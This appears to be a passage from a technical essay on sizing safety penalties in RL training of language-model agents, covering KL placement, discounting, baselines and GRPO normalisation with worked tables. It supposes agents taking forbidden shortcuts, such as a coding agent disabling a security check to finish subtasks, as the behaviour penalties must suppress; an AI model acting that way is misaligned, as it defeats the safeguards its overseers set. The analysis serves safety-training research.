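For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C needs to exceed only 0.106, but the penalty repeats at every step forever, so its discounted total on entering the unsafe state is 10.6. A trainer who applies the penalty once and ends the run would therefore need a penalty of about 10.6. If the run continued after the violation and could still earn full rewards, the one-time penalty would need to be about 111, which is roughly the range of rewards per step multiplied by the discount's effective horizon of 100 steps. Using 0.106 as a one-time penalty would make it at least a hundred times too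 small.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) analyses a single penalty applied at the moment of failure. The paper proves that some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe wherever safety is possible, and that any larger penalty also works. The threshold depends on the rewards, the discount and the time that can pass before failure. Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so the required penalty can grow exponentially with the delay before failure. RLHF typically avoids this problem because it doesn't discount.

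For runs without discounting, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, propose what they call the Minmax penalty. Here a run ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and the trainer replaces the final reward with a penalty if the state is unsafe. A sufficient reward for unsafe endings is anything below

min{ R_min , (R_min − R_max) · D / K }

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps before a run ends. K is the controllability (C in the paper), which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. Nangue Tasse and colleagues put it at 1 when the environment is deterministic and the agent can reach a safe goal, and it falls towards 0 as outcomes become more random.

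The proof assumes that an optimal policy is less safe than some alternative and derives a contradiction. The less safe policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min)·D in ordinary rewards before the run ends, but its chance of ending unsafely is at least K higher. A penalty larger than (R_max − R_min)·D/K therefore outweighs any possible gain. If rewards per step range from −0.01 to 0 and K is 1, the penalty must exceed 5 for a diameter D of 500 steps and 50 for a diameter of 5,000 steps.

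This is the clearest case of a penalty that must grow with run length, but it is hard to apply directly to language models. The definition of K takes a minimum over all pairs of different policies. Two policies that differ only in harmless wording are equally safe, which makes K zero and the penalty infinite. The argument works only if the minimum excludes equally safe pairs. The theorem's claim that any smaller penalty fails also seems too strong, because a much smaller penalty can be enough if the safe ending already earns more than the unsafe one.

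In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest values that the agent predicts for any state. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, builds its method on this gap. If longer runs accumulate more reward, the estimated penalty should rise automatically. It would reflect the KL penalty for staying clean only if the predicted values included that KL penalty.

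The third bound comes from language-model training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise expected reward minus λ times the amount by which expected harm exceeds a threshold d. If rewards are at most R_max in size, they prove that

λ ≥ R_max / ε

keeps the expected harm of the optimal policy below d + ε, at no loss of reward compared with the best policy that respects the threshold. Suppose that a policy exceeded the threshold by more than ε. It would score less than R_max − λ·ε, which is zero or below. A policy within the threshold would score at least zero, so the first policy could not have been optimal.

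The last step assumes that the policy within the threshold has a non-negative expected reward. If its reward could be as low as −R_max, the same argument would need twice the penalty. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, although training includes one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the safe policy needs a divergence of M nats. It is then only certain to score at least −β·M, and the bound becomes

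λ ≥ (R_max + β·M) / ε

For independent risky decisions, M is −n·ln(1 − h), so this bound also grows with the length of the run.

The bound is safe but often very loose. If harm is 1 for a violating run and 0 for a clean one, and d is 0, then λ is equivalent to the fixed penalty c. For a violation rate of at most 1% and a maximum reward of 1, the original bound gives a penalty of 100, while the optimal-policy formula gives less than 1.5 when the reference model violates in half of its runs and β is 0.1.

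None of these proofs includes a KL penalty, so Thomas and colleagues and *Safe Value Functions* can prove that a finite safety penalty ensures complete safety wherever safety is possible. Massiani and colleagues' 2025 analysis shows that with an entropy bonus, no finite penalty removes unsafe actions completely, but a large enough one brings their probability below any chosen level. In the grid-world experiments, raising the weight on entropy eventually overcame any fixed penalty, so Massiani and colleagues concluded that the penalty has to scale with that weight. The factor exp(−c/β) implies the same for language models. A developer who doubles β to stabilise training must also double c to keep the factor unchanged.

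### When the penalty must grow with length

The optimal-policy formula gives the penalty needed for a chosen violation rate. If the reference violates in a share p of its runs and the target is a share ε, then

c = β · [ ln( p / (1 − p) ) + ln( (1 − ε) / ε ) + ln G ]

Dymetman suggests a similar conversion for rewards that are either 0 or 1, in which developers choose a target rate of valid outputs instead of β.

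Trajectory length can affect the formula through p or G. The table uses a target violation rate of 1% and β = 0.1. In the first and last cases, the reference policy commits a violation in half of its runs.

| Steps in the run | One risky decision; violating raises the final reward from 0 to 1 | A risky decision at every step (h = 0.5), equal task reward | One risky decision; violating earns an extra 0.01 at every step |
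|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.46 | 7.39 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 69.8 | 10.5 |

An agent that receives one final reward between 0 and 1 can gain at most 1 from a violation, however long it works. If the reference model's chance of a clean run also stays the same as trajectories get longer, the penalty c does not need to grow. Many agent tasks have this kind of reward, so the steep growth in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' bound does not necessarily apply to them.

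When the trainer also rewards intermediate progress, such as each test passed or subtask completed, a violation early in a run can increase many later rewards. For example, a coding agent that disables a security check might complete every later subtask more easily. The penalty must then exceed the total reward gained from the violation. When a run instead contains many risky decisions, a larger single penalty works in principle, but penalizing each violation avoids the need to predict how many decisions there will be.

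### Scaling the rewards

The optimum depends on the ratios R/β and c/β, so multiplying every reward and penalty by a number k has the same effect as dividing β by k:

k·R − k·c·V − β·Σℓₜ = k · [ R − c·V − (β/k)·Σℓₜ ]

Multiplying the rewards, β and c by the same positive factor k does not change which policy is best. A reported β is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. A β of 0.01 with rewards between 0 and 1 gives the same optimum as a β of 1 with rewards between 0 and 100, if c is also multiplied by 100. Normalising rewards within a group also rescales them during training, by a factor that can differ from task to task.

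Multiplying only c, by contrast, also changes the weight of safety relative to task success. For example, suppose an agent has three options. It can take a forbidden shortcut that completes the task, which the reference model does 90% of the time. It can use a safe workaround that also completes the task, but the reference finds this only once in a million runs. Or it can give up, as the reference does the rest of the time, and earn nothing. A completed task is worth 1.

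| Setting | Forbidden shortcut | Safe workaround | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| c = 1, β = 0.1 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| c doubled to 2, β = 0.1 | 0.03% | 18% | 82% |
| All rewards and penalties doubled, β = 0.1 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.02% |

With c = 1, the penalty only cancels the reward for completing the task, so the shortcut remains the most common choice. Doubling c nearly eliminates the shortcut, but the model then gives up in most runs because the workaround is still too far from what the reference model would write. Doubling both the task reward and the penalty, which is equivalent to halving β, makes the reward for success large enough to outweigh that divergence.

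The last setting also lets the agent move further from the reference model in everything else it does, which weakens the protection against degenerate text and exploitation of flaws in the reward. It also leaves more violations than doubling c alone (0.2% compared with 0.03%). A developer can therefore adjust c to control violations and β to control how far the agent may move from the reference model to find safe alternatives, but neither replaces the other.

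### The costs of a very large penalty

At the exact optimum, a larger c never increases the violation rate, and once violations are negligible, raising c further barely changes the policy. Setting c to 1,000 could therefore seem to make these calculations unnecessary, but agents whose safe options are hard to reach can still give up, as the table shows, and training introduces other problems.

When safety scores are graded or contain errors, a large penalty also suppresses acceptable behaviour. Pandit and colleagues trained a chat model with λ fixed at 30. Their harm classifier rated every test response as safe, including responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Many responses also had low helpfulness scores, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to heavy penalties on borderline responses. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many jailbreak responses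 were still rated unsafe. For an agent, false alarms on legitimate tool calls would have a similar effect, because with a penalty of 1,000, even a 1% chance of a false alarm lowers the expected reward by ten times the reward for a successful task.

Large penalties can also slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties between 0 and 5 in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 at each step, and random moves replaced a quarter of its own. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, while large ones slowed convergence.

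Massiani and colleagues warn in both of their papers that a large penalty can cause numerical problems when a system estimates values with an approximate model such as a neural network. If returns range from −1,000 to 1, an error of 1% of that range is about 10, which is enough to hide the difference between success and failure at the task. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues add that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

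A large penalty can also make behaviour less varied when the model cannot represent the ideal policy exactly. At equal task reward, raising c has the same effect as lowering β in Dymetman's analysis of rewards that are either 0 or 1. One of its examples compares two policies on a task with five possible outputs, three of them valid. The first policy produces valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps them in nearly the same proportions as the reference model. The second is valid 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, the varied policy scores higher on the objective until the penalty for an invalid output reaches about 1.6, and the narrow policy scores higher above that. An agent trained with a very large c could settle on a few routes that almost never lead to violations, even when the reference model can do the task safely in many other ways.

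## KL in the reward or in the loss

The optimal policy depends only on the objective, but training approaches it through many small updates, each based on a limited number of sampled trajectories. A single update can give the KL and safety penalties very different relative weights from those in the objective. The difference depends largely on whether the training code applies the KL term in the reward or in the loss, because KL in the reward penalizes a token for later divergence and KL in the loss does not.

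### One token's update

A policy-gradient method adds up one term for every token the model wrote:

update = w₁·g₁ + w₂·g₂ + … + w_T·g_T

Here gₜ is the gradient of log π(yₜ | hₜ), the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes token yₜ more likely in its context. The coefficient wₜ sets how far to move and, like an advantage, can be negative. With KL in the reward and no discounting, the coefficient is

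wₜ = R(τ) − c·V(τ) − b − β·(ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T)

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward of other trajectories for the same task. With KL in the loss, using GRPO's estimator, it is

wₜ = R(τ) − c·V(τ) − b − β·(1 − rₜ)

where rₜ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. When the two models nearly agree, 1 − rₜ is close to the log-ratio ℓₜ.

Both forms are in current use. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains without a separate value model and subtracts the sum of later log-ratios from the final reward. The *REINFORCE++* page in the documentation for RLinf, a training library, gives the same formula with an example β of 0.001. GRPO puts the KL term in the loss.

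Suppose an agent makes a forbidden call, later tokens diverge by an average of 0.01 nats each, the KL coefficient β is 0.01, and the safety penalty c is 1. The safety penalty adds −1 to the coefficient of each token in the call. With KL in the reward, later divergence adds −0.05 to that coefficient if the run has 500 tokens left and −4.8 if it has 48,000 left. With KL in the loss, the KL term adds about −0.001 for a token with a log-ratio of 0.13, regardless of how many tokens are left.

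Most of the 4.8 has no systematic effect on whether the agent learns to avoid the call. The reason is an identity that holds in any context h:

Σ π(y | h) · ∇ log π(y | h) = Σ ∇π(y | h) = ∇1 = 0

Because the sums run over all possible next tokens, an amount that is the same whichever token the policy samples cancels on average. If the agent would diverge by another 480 nats with or without the forbidden call, the 4.8 penalty makes individual updates noisier but does not push the policy toward or away from the call. It does so only to the extent that the divergence after the call differs from the divergence after its alternatives.

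*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early token changes which contexts the model reaches later, and so changes the divergence there. A purely local KL penalty in the loss misses this effect, even when the training data come from the current policy.

The omission can help or hurt safety. In the earlier example, a 100-token safe workaround has a total KL penalty of 1.4 at a β of 0.1. With KL in the reward, all of that penalty applies to the token that starts the workaround, and it exceeds the safety penalty of 1. With KL in the loss, the penalty on that token is only about 0.013, so avoiding the violation easily outweighs it. Each of the other 99 tokens still has a small KL penalty, which discourages the unfamiliar wording but not the decision to start. But an unsafe route that needs a lot of unfamiliar text gets the same advantage.

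With KL in the loss, the length of the run does not affect the balance between the two penalties at any one token, but it can affect their balance in the whole update. On average, the safety penalty contributes to the gradient only at tokens that affect the chance of a violation, which may be a few dozen. The KL term contributes at every token where the two models differ, and a longer run can add thousands of these. Because all tokens share the same parameters, the combined KL gradient could undo part of what the agent learned at the forbidden call if it conflicts with the safety gradient.

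### Which placements give the true gradient

Trainers mostly estimate the divergence at a token in one of two ways, known as K1 and K3:

K1ₜ = −ln rₜ = ℓₜ

K3ₜ = rₜ − 1 − ln rₜ

Over the policy's own samples, rₜ averages to 1, so K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence. In the earlier two-token example, where the probability of one token rose from 0.5 to 0.57, K1 is 0.13 for that token and −0.15 for the other, while K3 is 0.008 and 0.012. Both average about 0.01, but K3 is never negative and varies much less in this example, which is why it is popular.

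An estimator can have the right average and still produce the wrong gradient, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows. The policy affects the expected divergence in two ways: it appears inside the estimator, and it determines which tokens the trainer samples. With K for either estimator, the product rule gives one term for each:

∇E[ΣKₜ] = E[Σ∇Kₜ] + E[(ΣKₜ)·(Σgₜ)]

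Putting the estimator in the loss produces only the first term, because automatic differentiation does not pass gradients through the sampling step. Putting it in the reward produces only the second term.

For K1, the first term is zero because the reference model is frozen, so the gradient of ℓₜ is gₜ, which averages to zero by the identity above. K1 in the loss therefore applies no KL penalty on average, however large β is, and only adds noise. K1 in the reward gives the full true gradient. Products of a token's gradient with log-ratios from earlier tokens also average to zero, and dropping them leaves the sum over later tokens in the first formula for wₜ.

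For K3 in the loss, the gradient at a token is (1 − rₜ)·gₜ. The average of gₜ is zero, and the average of −rₜ·gₜ is

−Σ π(y | h) · [π_ref(y | h) / π(y | h)] · ∇ log π(y | h) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. It still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but with a different strength from the intended penalty.

Putting K3 in the reward accounts correctly for later divergence but can move the current token's probability in the wrong direction. In the example, the penalty is 0.008 for the token that the policy has made more likely and 0.012 for the one it has made less likely. Subtracting these penalties from the reward makes the less likely token even rarer, which moves the policy further from the reference model.

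Using K3 in both places restores the true gradient. The unwanted parts cancel, and the KL part of the coefficient becomes

−β·(ℓₜ + K3ₜ₊₁ + … + K3_T)

Yao and colleagues derive the same expression. Another estimator, K2, is half the squared log-ratio. Its gradient in the loss is ℓₜ·gₜ, which is correct for the token's own divergence. Hu and colleagues put K2 in the loss in the version of their method they recommend for tool-using agents.

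| Placement | Average effect at the token itself | Counts later divergence |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Yes |
| K1 in the loss | None | No |
| K2 in the loss | Correct | No |
| K3 in the reward | Can push away from the reference model | Yes |
| K3 in the loss | Reduces the swapped divergence | No |
| K3 in both | Correct | Yes |

### What the swapped divergence does to a safety penalty

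K3 in the loss is the standard GRPO form, so it matters how a fixed safety penalty performs against it. For a single choice, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* gives the policy that maximizes reward under the swapped divergence:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − reward(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reward now enters through a fraction instead of an exponential, and a fraction suppresses bad options far more weakly.

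Suppose a run contains one risky decision, the reference model violates half the time, both options earn the same task reward, β is 0.1 and c is 1. The best policy under the swapped divergence then violates in about one run in 21, compared with the one in 22,000 calculated earlier for the intended objective. The gap widens as the target gets stricter.

| Target violation rate | Penalty c under the intended KL | Penalty c under the swapped KL |
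|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | 50 |

If the policy makes the forbidden call once in 1,000 runs, rₜ is 500 when it does. The KL term then adds about 50 to the call's coefficient, while the safety penalty subtracts 1. With K1 in the reward, the call's own log-ratio would add only 0.62.

This difference does not depend on run length, and it could easily matter more than length for a developer who picks c from the exponential formula but trains with K3 in the loss. However, the strong pull back towards the call occurs only in the rare runs that contain the call, so a short training run may never sample one. The calculation also uses raw rewards, whereas GRPO rescales them within each group.

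### Results from training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used five responses per problem, and the baseline for each response was the average reward of the other four.

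| Configuration | Result on MATH |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| K3 in the loss | Stable, with lower scores |
| K1 in the loss | Unstable at some values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

K1 in the loss should behave like training with no KL penalty, and in the stable Qwen runs it did. Llama was stable at only one of the four values of β. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused the instability, even though the noise averages to zero.

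At a β of 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions for Qwen. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 53% accuracy would count as 6%. Shah and colleagues also tried K3 in both the reward and the loss with Qwen at a β of 0.1. This beat K3 in the loss alone on every task, as the derivation would suggest, and beat K1 in the reward on the science questions.

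The same β may regularize the policy by different amounts in the reward and in the loss, which weakens the comparison. Scores rose as β fell, so one configuration could score higher only because it restrained the policy less. Shah and colleagues measured the swapped divergence and the randomness of the policy's outputs during training, but neither measurement explained the difference in scores.

They also tested asynchronous training, which large training runs often use to save time. In this setup, responses come from an older version of the model being trained, so none of the four configurations gives the true gradient. With a β of 0.005 and responses of up to 4,096 tokens, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss stabilized training that was unstable without a KL penalty.

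The main MATH experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens. A 40,000-token agent run sums about 40 times as many log-ratios, so good results for K1 in the reward at 1,024 tokens do not show that it remains the better choice for agents. None of the tests included a safety penalty.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* suggests that the choice matters more when the two models are far apart. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MATH with a β of 0.001 reached similar rewards for a given divergence with K3 in the loss and with the correct gradient. A second experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by reducing the KL divergence between them, and K3 in the loss made little progress. The correct gradient for each token's own divergence worked better, and including the divergence at later tokens worked better still.

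An agent trained by reinforcement learning falls somewhere between these cases. Its divergence is close to zero at most tokens, where K1 and K3 have nearly the same effect in their stable placements. Their effects differ at the few tokens that training changes strongly, which may include a forbidden call. When the total divergence is large, such as the 228 nats measured on Terminal-Bench, the amount that comes after a token can also vary widely with the choice made there, and KL in the loss ignores that variation.

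### Discounting a late safety penalty

With KL in the reward, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks each reward according to how many tokens later it arrives:

wₜ = γ^(T−t)·(R(τ) − c·V(τ)) − b − β·(ℓₜ + γ·ℓₜ₊₁ + γ²·ℓₜ₊₂ + …)

A safety penalty at the end of the run is discounted over all the remaining tokens, while much of the KL penalty comes from nearby tokens and is barely discounted. The table shows both penalties for a token with 5,000 tokens left, assuming a KL of 0.01 nats per token, β = 0.01 and c = 1.

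| Discount per token (γ) | Safety penalty that reaches the token | KL penalty that reaches the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | about 10⁻²² | 0.01 |

Discounting at γ = 0.999 reduces the safety penalty from twice the KL penalty to about a fifteenth of it. A baseline can remove the part of the KL penalty shared by every choice, but it cannot restore the safety penalty to its original size. Cutting forbidden calls from 50% to 1% incurs a KL penalty of 0.0064, which is negligible against a safety penalty of 1 but almost as large as a safety penalty discounted to 0.007.

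Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* that when a method estimates the value of each token and γ is too small, the estimate mainly reflects future KL penalties rather than the goal of training, especially near the start of a long text. They proposed learning a separate reward for each token instead. Their experiments involved only short texts (five-token prompts and news summaries).

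The observation is now mostly of historical interest for language models, because RLHF typically does not discount. It matters again if a developer reuses settings from robotics or games, where a discount factor of 0.99 per step is common. That factor leaves 61% of a penalty after 50 turns if it is applied once per turn, and less than 1% after 500 tokens if it is applied once per token.

A similar decay can occur even with γ = 1. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a value model alongside the policy, usually blends actual rewards with the value model's predictions. A parameter λ controls the blend, and the direct influence of later rewards and predictions is multiplied by γλ with each token. At λ = 0.95, it falls below 1% after 90 tokens. An accurate value model makes up for this by lowering its prediction as soon as the agent makes a forbidden call, so the penalty shows up at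 the right token. If the value model has not learned to lower its prediction at the call, the early tokens get almost no safety signal. Hu and colleagues avoid both forms of decay by using no value model and setting γ and λ to 1.

### Noise from thousands of log-ratios

Without discounting, KL in the reward instead makes early tokens' coefficients noisy, because log-ratios vary from sample to sample and each coefficient contains the sum of all the later ones. If the log-ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, their sum over n tokens has a standard deviation of 0.2·√n, which is 40 nats for 40,000 tokens.

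| Tokens left in the run | Spread of the summed log-ratios | In reward at β = 0.01 | In reward at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 nats | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 nats | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 20 nats | 0.2 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 40 nats | 0.4 | 2 |

With c = 1, a spread of 0.4 leaves the safety penalty fairly visible in a single run. At a spread of 2, measuring the effect of a forbidden call with the same precision takes 25 runs. The number of runs needed to average out this noise grows in proportion to the number of tokens left. At RLinf's example β of 0.001, the spread at 40,000 tokens is only 0.04.

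It is reasonable to treat one part of the noise as independent across tokens. The difference between a log-ratio and its expected value in that context is uncorrelated with the differences at other tokens, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of length. But the expected values also differ between runs. When log-ratios are small, a standard deviation of 0.2 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.02 nats per token. At that rate, a run that is 20,000 tokens longer than another accumulates 400 more nats, which lowers its reward by 4 more units at a β of 0.01. This reduction is part of the objective, but it can make a safety penalty of 1 hard to detect when a trainer compares a few runs of very different lengths.

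When tools respond deterministically, the noise would disappear at the exact optimum, because the rearranged optimal-policy formula makes the reward after both penalties equal β·log Z in every trajectory. With task rewards between 0 and 1 and c = 1, the spread of the whole run's KL penalty then cannot exceed 1. A spread of 2 is therefore a sign that the policy is still far from the optimum, and a spread this large also slows progress towards it.

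KL in the loss avoids summing the log-ratios but ignores later divergence. Using K3 in both places is a possible compromise. If log-ratios are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the sum of 40,000 K3 terms has a standard deviation of about 6 nats, compared with 40 for the sum of the log-ratios. This advantage could vanish if the policy samples tokens that it has made very unlikely, since K3 can be extremely large for those.

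Long runs produce noisy updates even without a KL penalty, because the final reward multiplies the sum of all the token gradients. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, explains that for a run of T tokens, the variance of this sum contains T terms for single tokens and T(T−1)/2 for pairs of tokens. The variance grows in proportion to length if gradients at different tokens are uncorrelated, but it can grow with the square of length if they all tend to point the same way. This noise affects the safety penalty whether the KL term is in the reward or in the loss.

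### What a baseline can remove

A baseline removes the part of the reward that a trainer can predict without knowing which token the policy chose. In a run that accumulates 500 nats at a β of 0.01, the total KL penalty is 5, and a baseline can remove most of it at the first token. It cannot remove the random variation of later log-ratios around their expected values, so the spreads in the table above would largely remain.

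Removing even the predictable part requires a suitable baseline, because the sum of later log-ratios is largest at the start of a run and shrinks to almost nothing at the end. Hu and colleagues subtract one average over every token in the batch. If the KL part rises steadily from −5 at the first token to 0 at the last, subtracting the average of −2.5 leaves −2.5 at the start and +2.5 at the end. These remainders cancel on average but add noise larger than a safety penalty of 1. At a β of 0.001, the remainders at the start and end would be only 0.25 in size.

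*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* tested two remedies in its imitation experiment. One subtracts the average summed log-ratio of the other responses in the batch, and the other drops the log-ratios of earlier tokens. Each sped up learning compared with the plain version of the full gradient. But the paper notes that a useful baseline for each token is hard to compute.

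Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, propose one that needs no value model. At each position t, it is a weighted average, over the responses to the same problem, of the reward still to come:

bₜ = Σᵢ Gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾·Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reward that response i receives from position t onwards. Wₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ measures how much gradient the response has produced so far, so the baseline fits most closely the responses that would contribute the most noise. Calculating true gradient sizes would be too expensive. Li and colleagues approximate each token's contribution from the policy's output probabilities:

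1 − 2·π(yₜ | hₜ) + Σ π(v | hₜ)²

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A token that the policy was certain to write contributes nothing, and a surprising token contributes more. The baseline is optimal only under some simplifying assumptions, including that gradients at different tokens in a response tend to point in similar directions.

Li and colleagues compared the new baseline with GRPO and other methods on mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 tokens per response. In one setting, Qwen2.5-7B could write and run Python code over up to five turns. Its best score on the AIME 2025 competition was 28.1% with the new baseline and 18.5% with GRPO, and on AIME 2024 it was 41.5% and 27.6%. Most of the other methods collapsed within about 100 training steps here, while the new baseline remained stable, including in tests with 16,000 tokens and ten turns. Training with four responses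 per problem worked about as well as with 32 and used roughly two-thirds fewer tokens.

In the experiments, length was also a poor predictor of noise. Estimated gradient size varied widely among responses of the same length, and longer responses to the same problem tended to have smaller gradients. A baseline that used length as a substitute for gradient size collapsed early.

All of these runs had a KL coefficient of zero and a single reward at the end, so Gₜ was the same at every position in a response. With KL in the reward, Gₜ would include the later log-ratios, and comparing responses at the same position would remove much of the trend that a single batch average leaves in. Differences in length would still distort the comparison, because at token 10,000 one response may be about to finish while another has 40,000 more log-ratios to come.

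## Averaging over length and normalising within groups

Averaging over length changes the balance between the KL and safety penalties only if it applies to the KL term alone. Rescaling rewards within a group of trajectories can make the size of the safety penalty irrelevant.

### Summing, averaging and dividing

The table uses the earlier example, with 0.01 nats of divergence per token, β = 0.01, c = 1 and the KL term in the reward. It compares summing the KL penalty, averaging it over the run's tokens, and dividing everything by length.

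| Treatment | Tokens | KL term | Safety term | KL relative to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum the KL | 500 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Sum the KL | 50,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Average the KL only | 500 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Average the KL only | 50,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Divide both by length | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Divide both by length | 50,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 5 |

Averaging only the KL term is equivalent to using a coefficient of β/T for a run of T tokens. The safety penalty stays larger than the KL penalty at any length, but the KL penalty almost disappears in long runs. Raising β to 500 would restore the KL penalty's original strength at 50,000 tokens but make it a hundred times too strong at 500 tokens. Averaging also rewards padding. An agent that diverges by 500 nats over 50,000 tokens could halve its KL penalty by copying another 50,000 tokens of routine text,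 whereas a summed penalty would stay the same.

GRPO divides the whole loss by length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets its rule beside that of DAPO:

GRPO: (1/G) · Σᵢ [ (1/Tᵢ) · Σₜ uᵢₜ ]

DAPO: ( Σᵢ Σₜ uᵢₜ ) / ( Σᵢ Tᵢ )

Here G is the number of trajectories in the group, Tᵢ is the length of trajectory i, and uᵢₜ is the contribution of one token. With KL in the loss, uᵢₜ contains an advantage term and a KL term. Although a trajectory has one reward and thousands of log-ratios, every token carries the trajectory's advantage, so GRPO's formula averages both terms and leaves their ratio at each token unchanged.

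GRPO gives every run equal weight, so a token in a 50,000-token run counts a hundredth as much as one in a 500-token run. DAPO gives every token in the group equal weight, so the longer run counts a hundred times as much as the shorter one. The documentation of verl, a widely used training library, warns that GRPO's original averaging rule may be unstable with long reasoning, and its GRPO examples average over all tokens instead.

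Under either rule, as with a plain sum, a longer run has more KL terms, but the forbidden call stays the same length. A 30-token call makes up 6% of a 500-token run and 0.06% of a 50,000-token run.

### Why c can cancel out

GRPO's group normalisation turns each run's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose eight runs earn the same task reward and one of them violates. Its reward is 7c/8 below the group mean, and the standard deviation is √7·c/8. Its advantage is therefore

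−(7c/8) / (√7·c/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

while each clean run gets +0.38. The penalty c cancels, so a penalty of 0.01 and a penalty of 100 produce the same update. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which gives −2.47 instead, again for any c.)

The size of c matters when task results also differ. In the next table, four of the eight runs complete the task and earn 1, but one of those four also commits a violation. The other four fail the task without a violation and earn 0.

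| Penalty c | Clean success | Clean failure | Violating success | Gap between clean success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | −0.94 | 0.13 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.08 | −2.52 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −2.62 | 0.32 |

At c = 0.5, the update still reinforces the violating run. At c = 1, it treats that run as an ordinary failure, which matches the raw rewards. A larger c gives the violating run a lower advantage than an ordinary failure, but that advantage can never fall below −2.65, and the gap between clean success and clean failure keeps shrinking as c grows. Raising c from 5 to 10 makes the violating run's advantage about 4% more negative and halves that gap. At c = 5 and above, clean failures get a positive advantage because the penalty pulls the group mean below zero. Groups without a violation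 are unaffected, so little task signal is lost overall when violations are rare.

A trainer can avoid the cancellation by not dividing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402*, a guide to its Tinker training service, only subtracts the group mean, which leaves the lone violator with −0.875c. The tutorial's reason is that division gives very easy and very hard tasks disproportionately large gradients. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise objects that division amplifies groups whose rewards barely differ.

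Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a compromise in which the trainer subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Suppose half of all runs succeed and 1% violate, independently of success. If one run in a group violates and the rewards are otherwise equal, that run gets an advantage of about −1.7 at c = 1 and −6.2 at c = 5. The same increase in c shrinks the gap between clean success and failure from 1.96 to 1.42 in every group, including those without a violation. Raising c therefore continues to strengthen the penalty over a wider range of values than under per-group normalisation, although the effect would eventually saturate here too.

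### Which KL terms the division reaches

If the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from each run's reward before normalising, the division preserves the ratio between the two penalties. But random differences in KL between runs also add to the standard deviation. The earlier calculation for 40,000-token runs gave a spread of 0.4 in the KL penalty at β = 0.01 and 2 at β = 0.05. If that variation is unrelated to the violation, a violator with an average KL penalty gets an advantage of −1.7 at β = 0.01 and −0.43 at β = 0.05, instead of −2.65. Raising c helps again here, because the KL variation does not grow with c. With a spread of 2, raising c to 5 brings the advantage back to −1.7.

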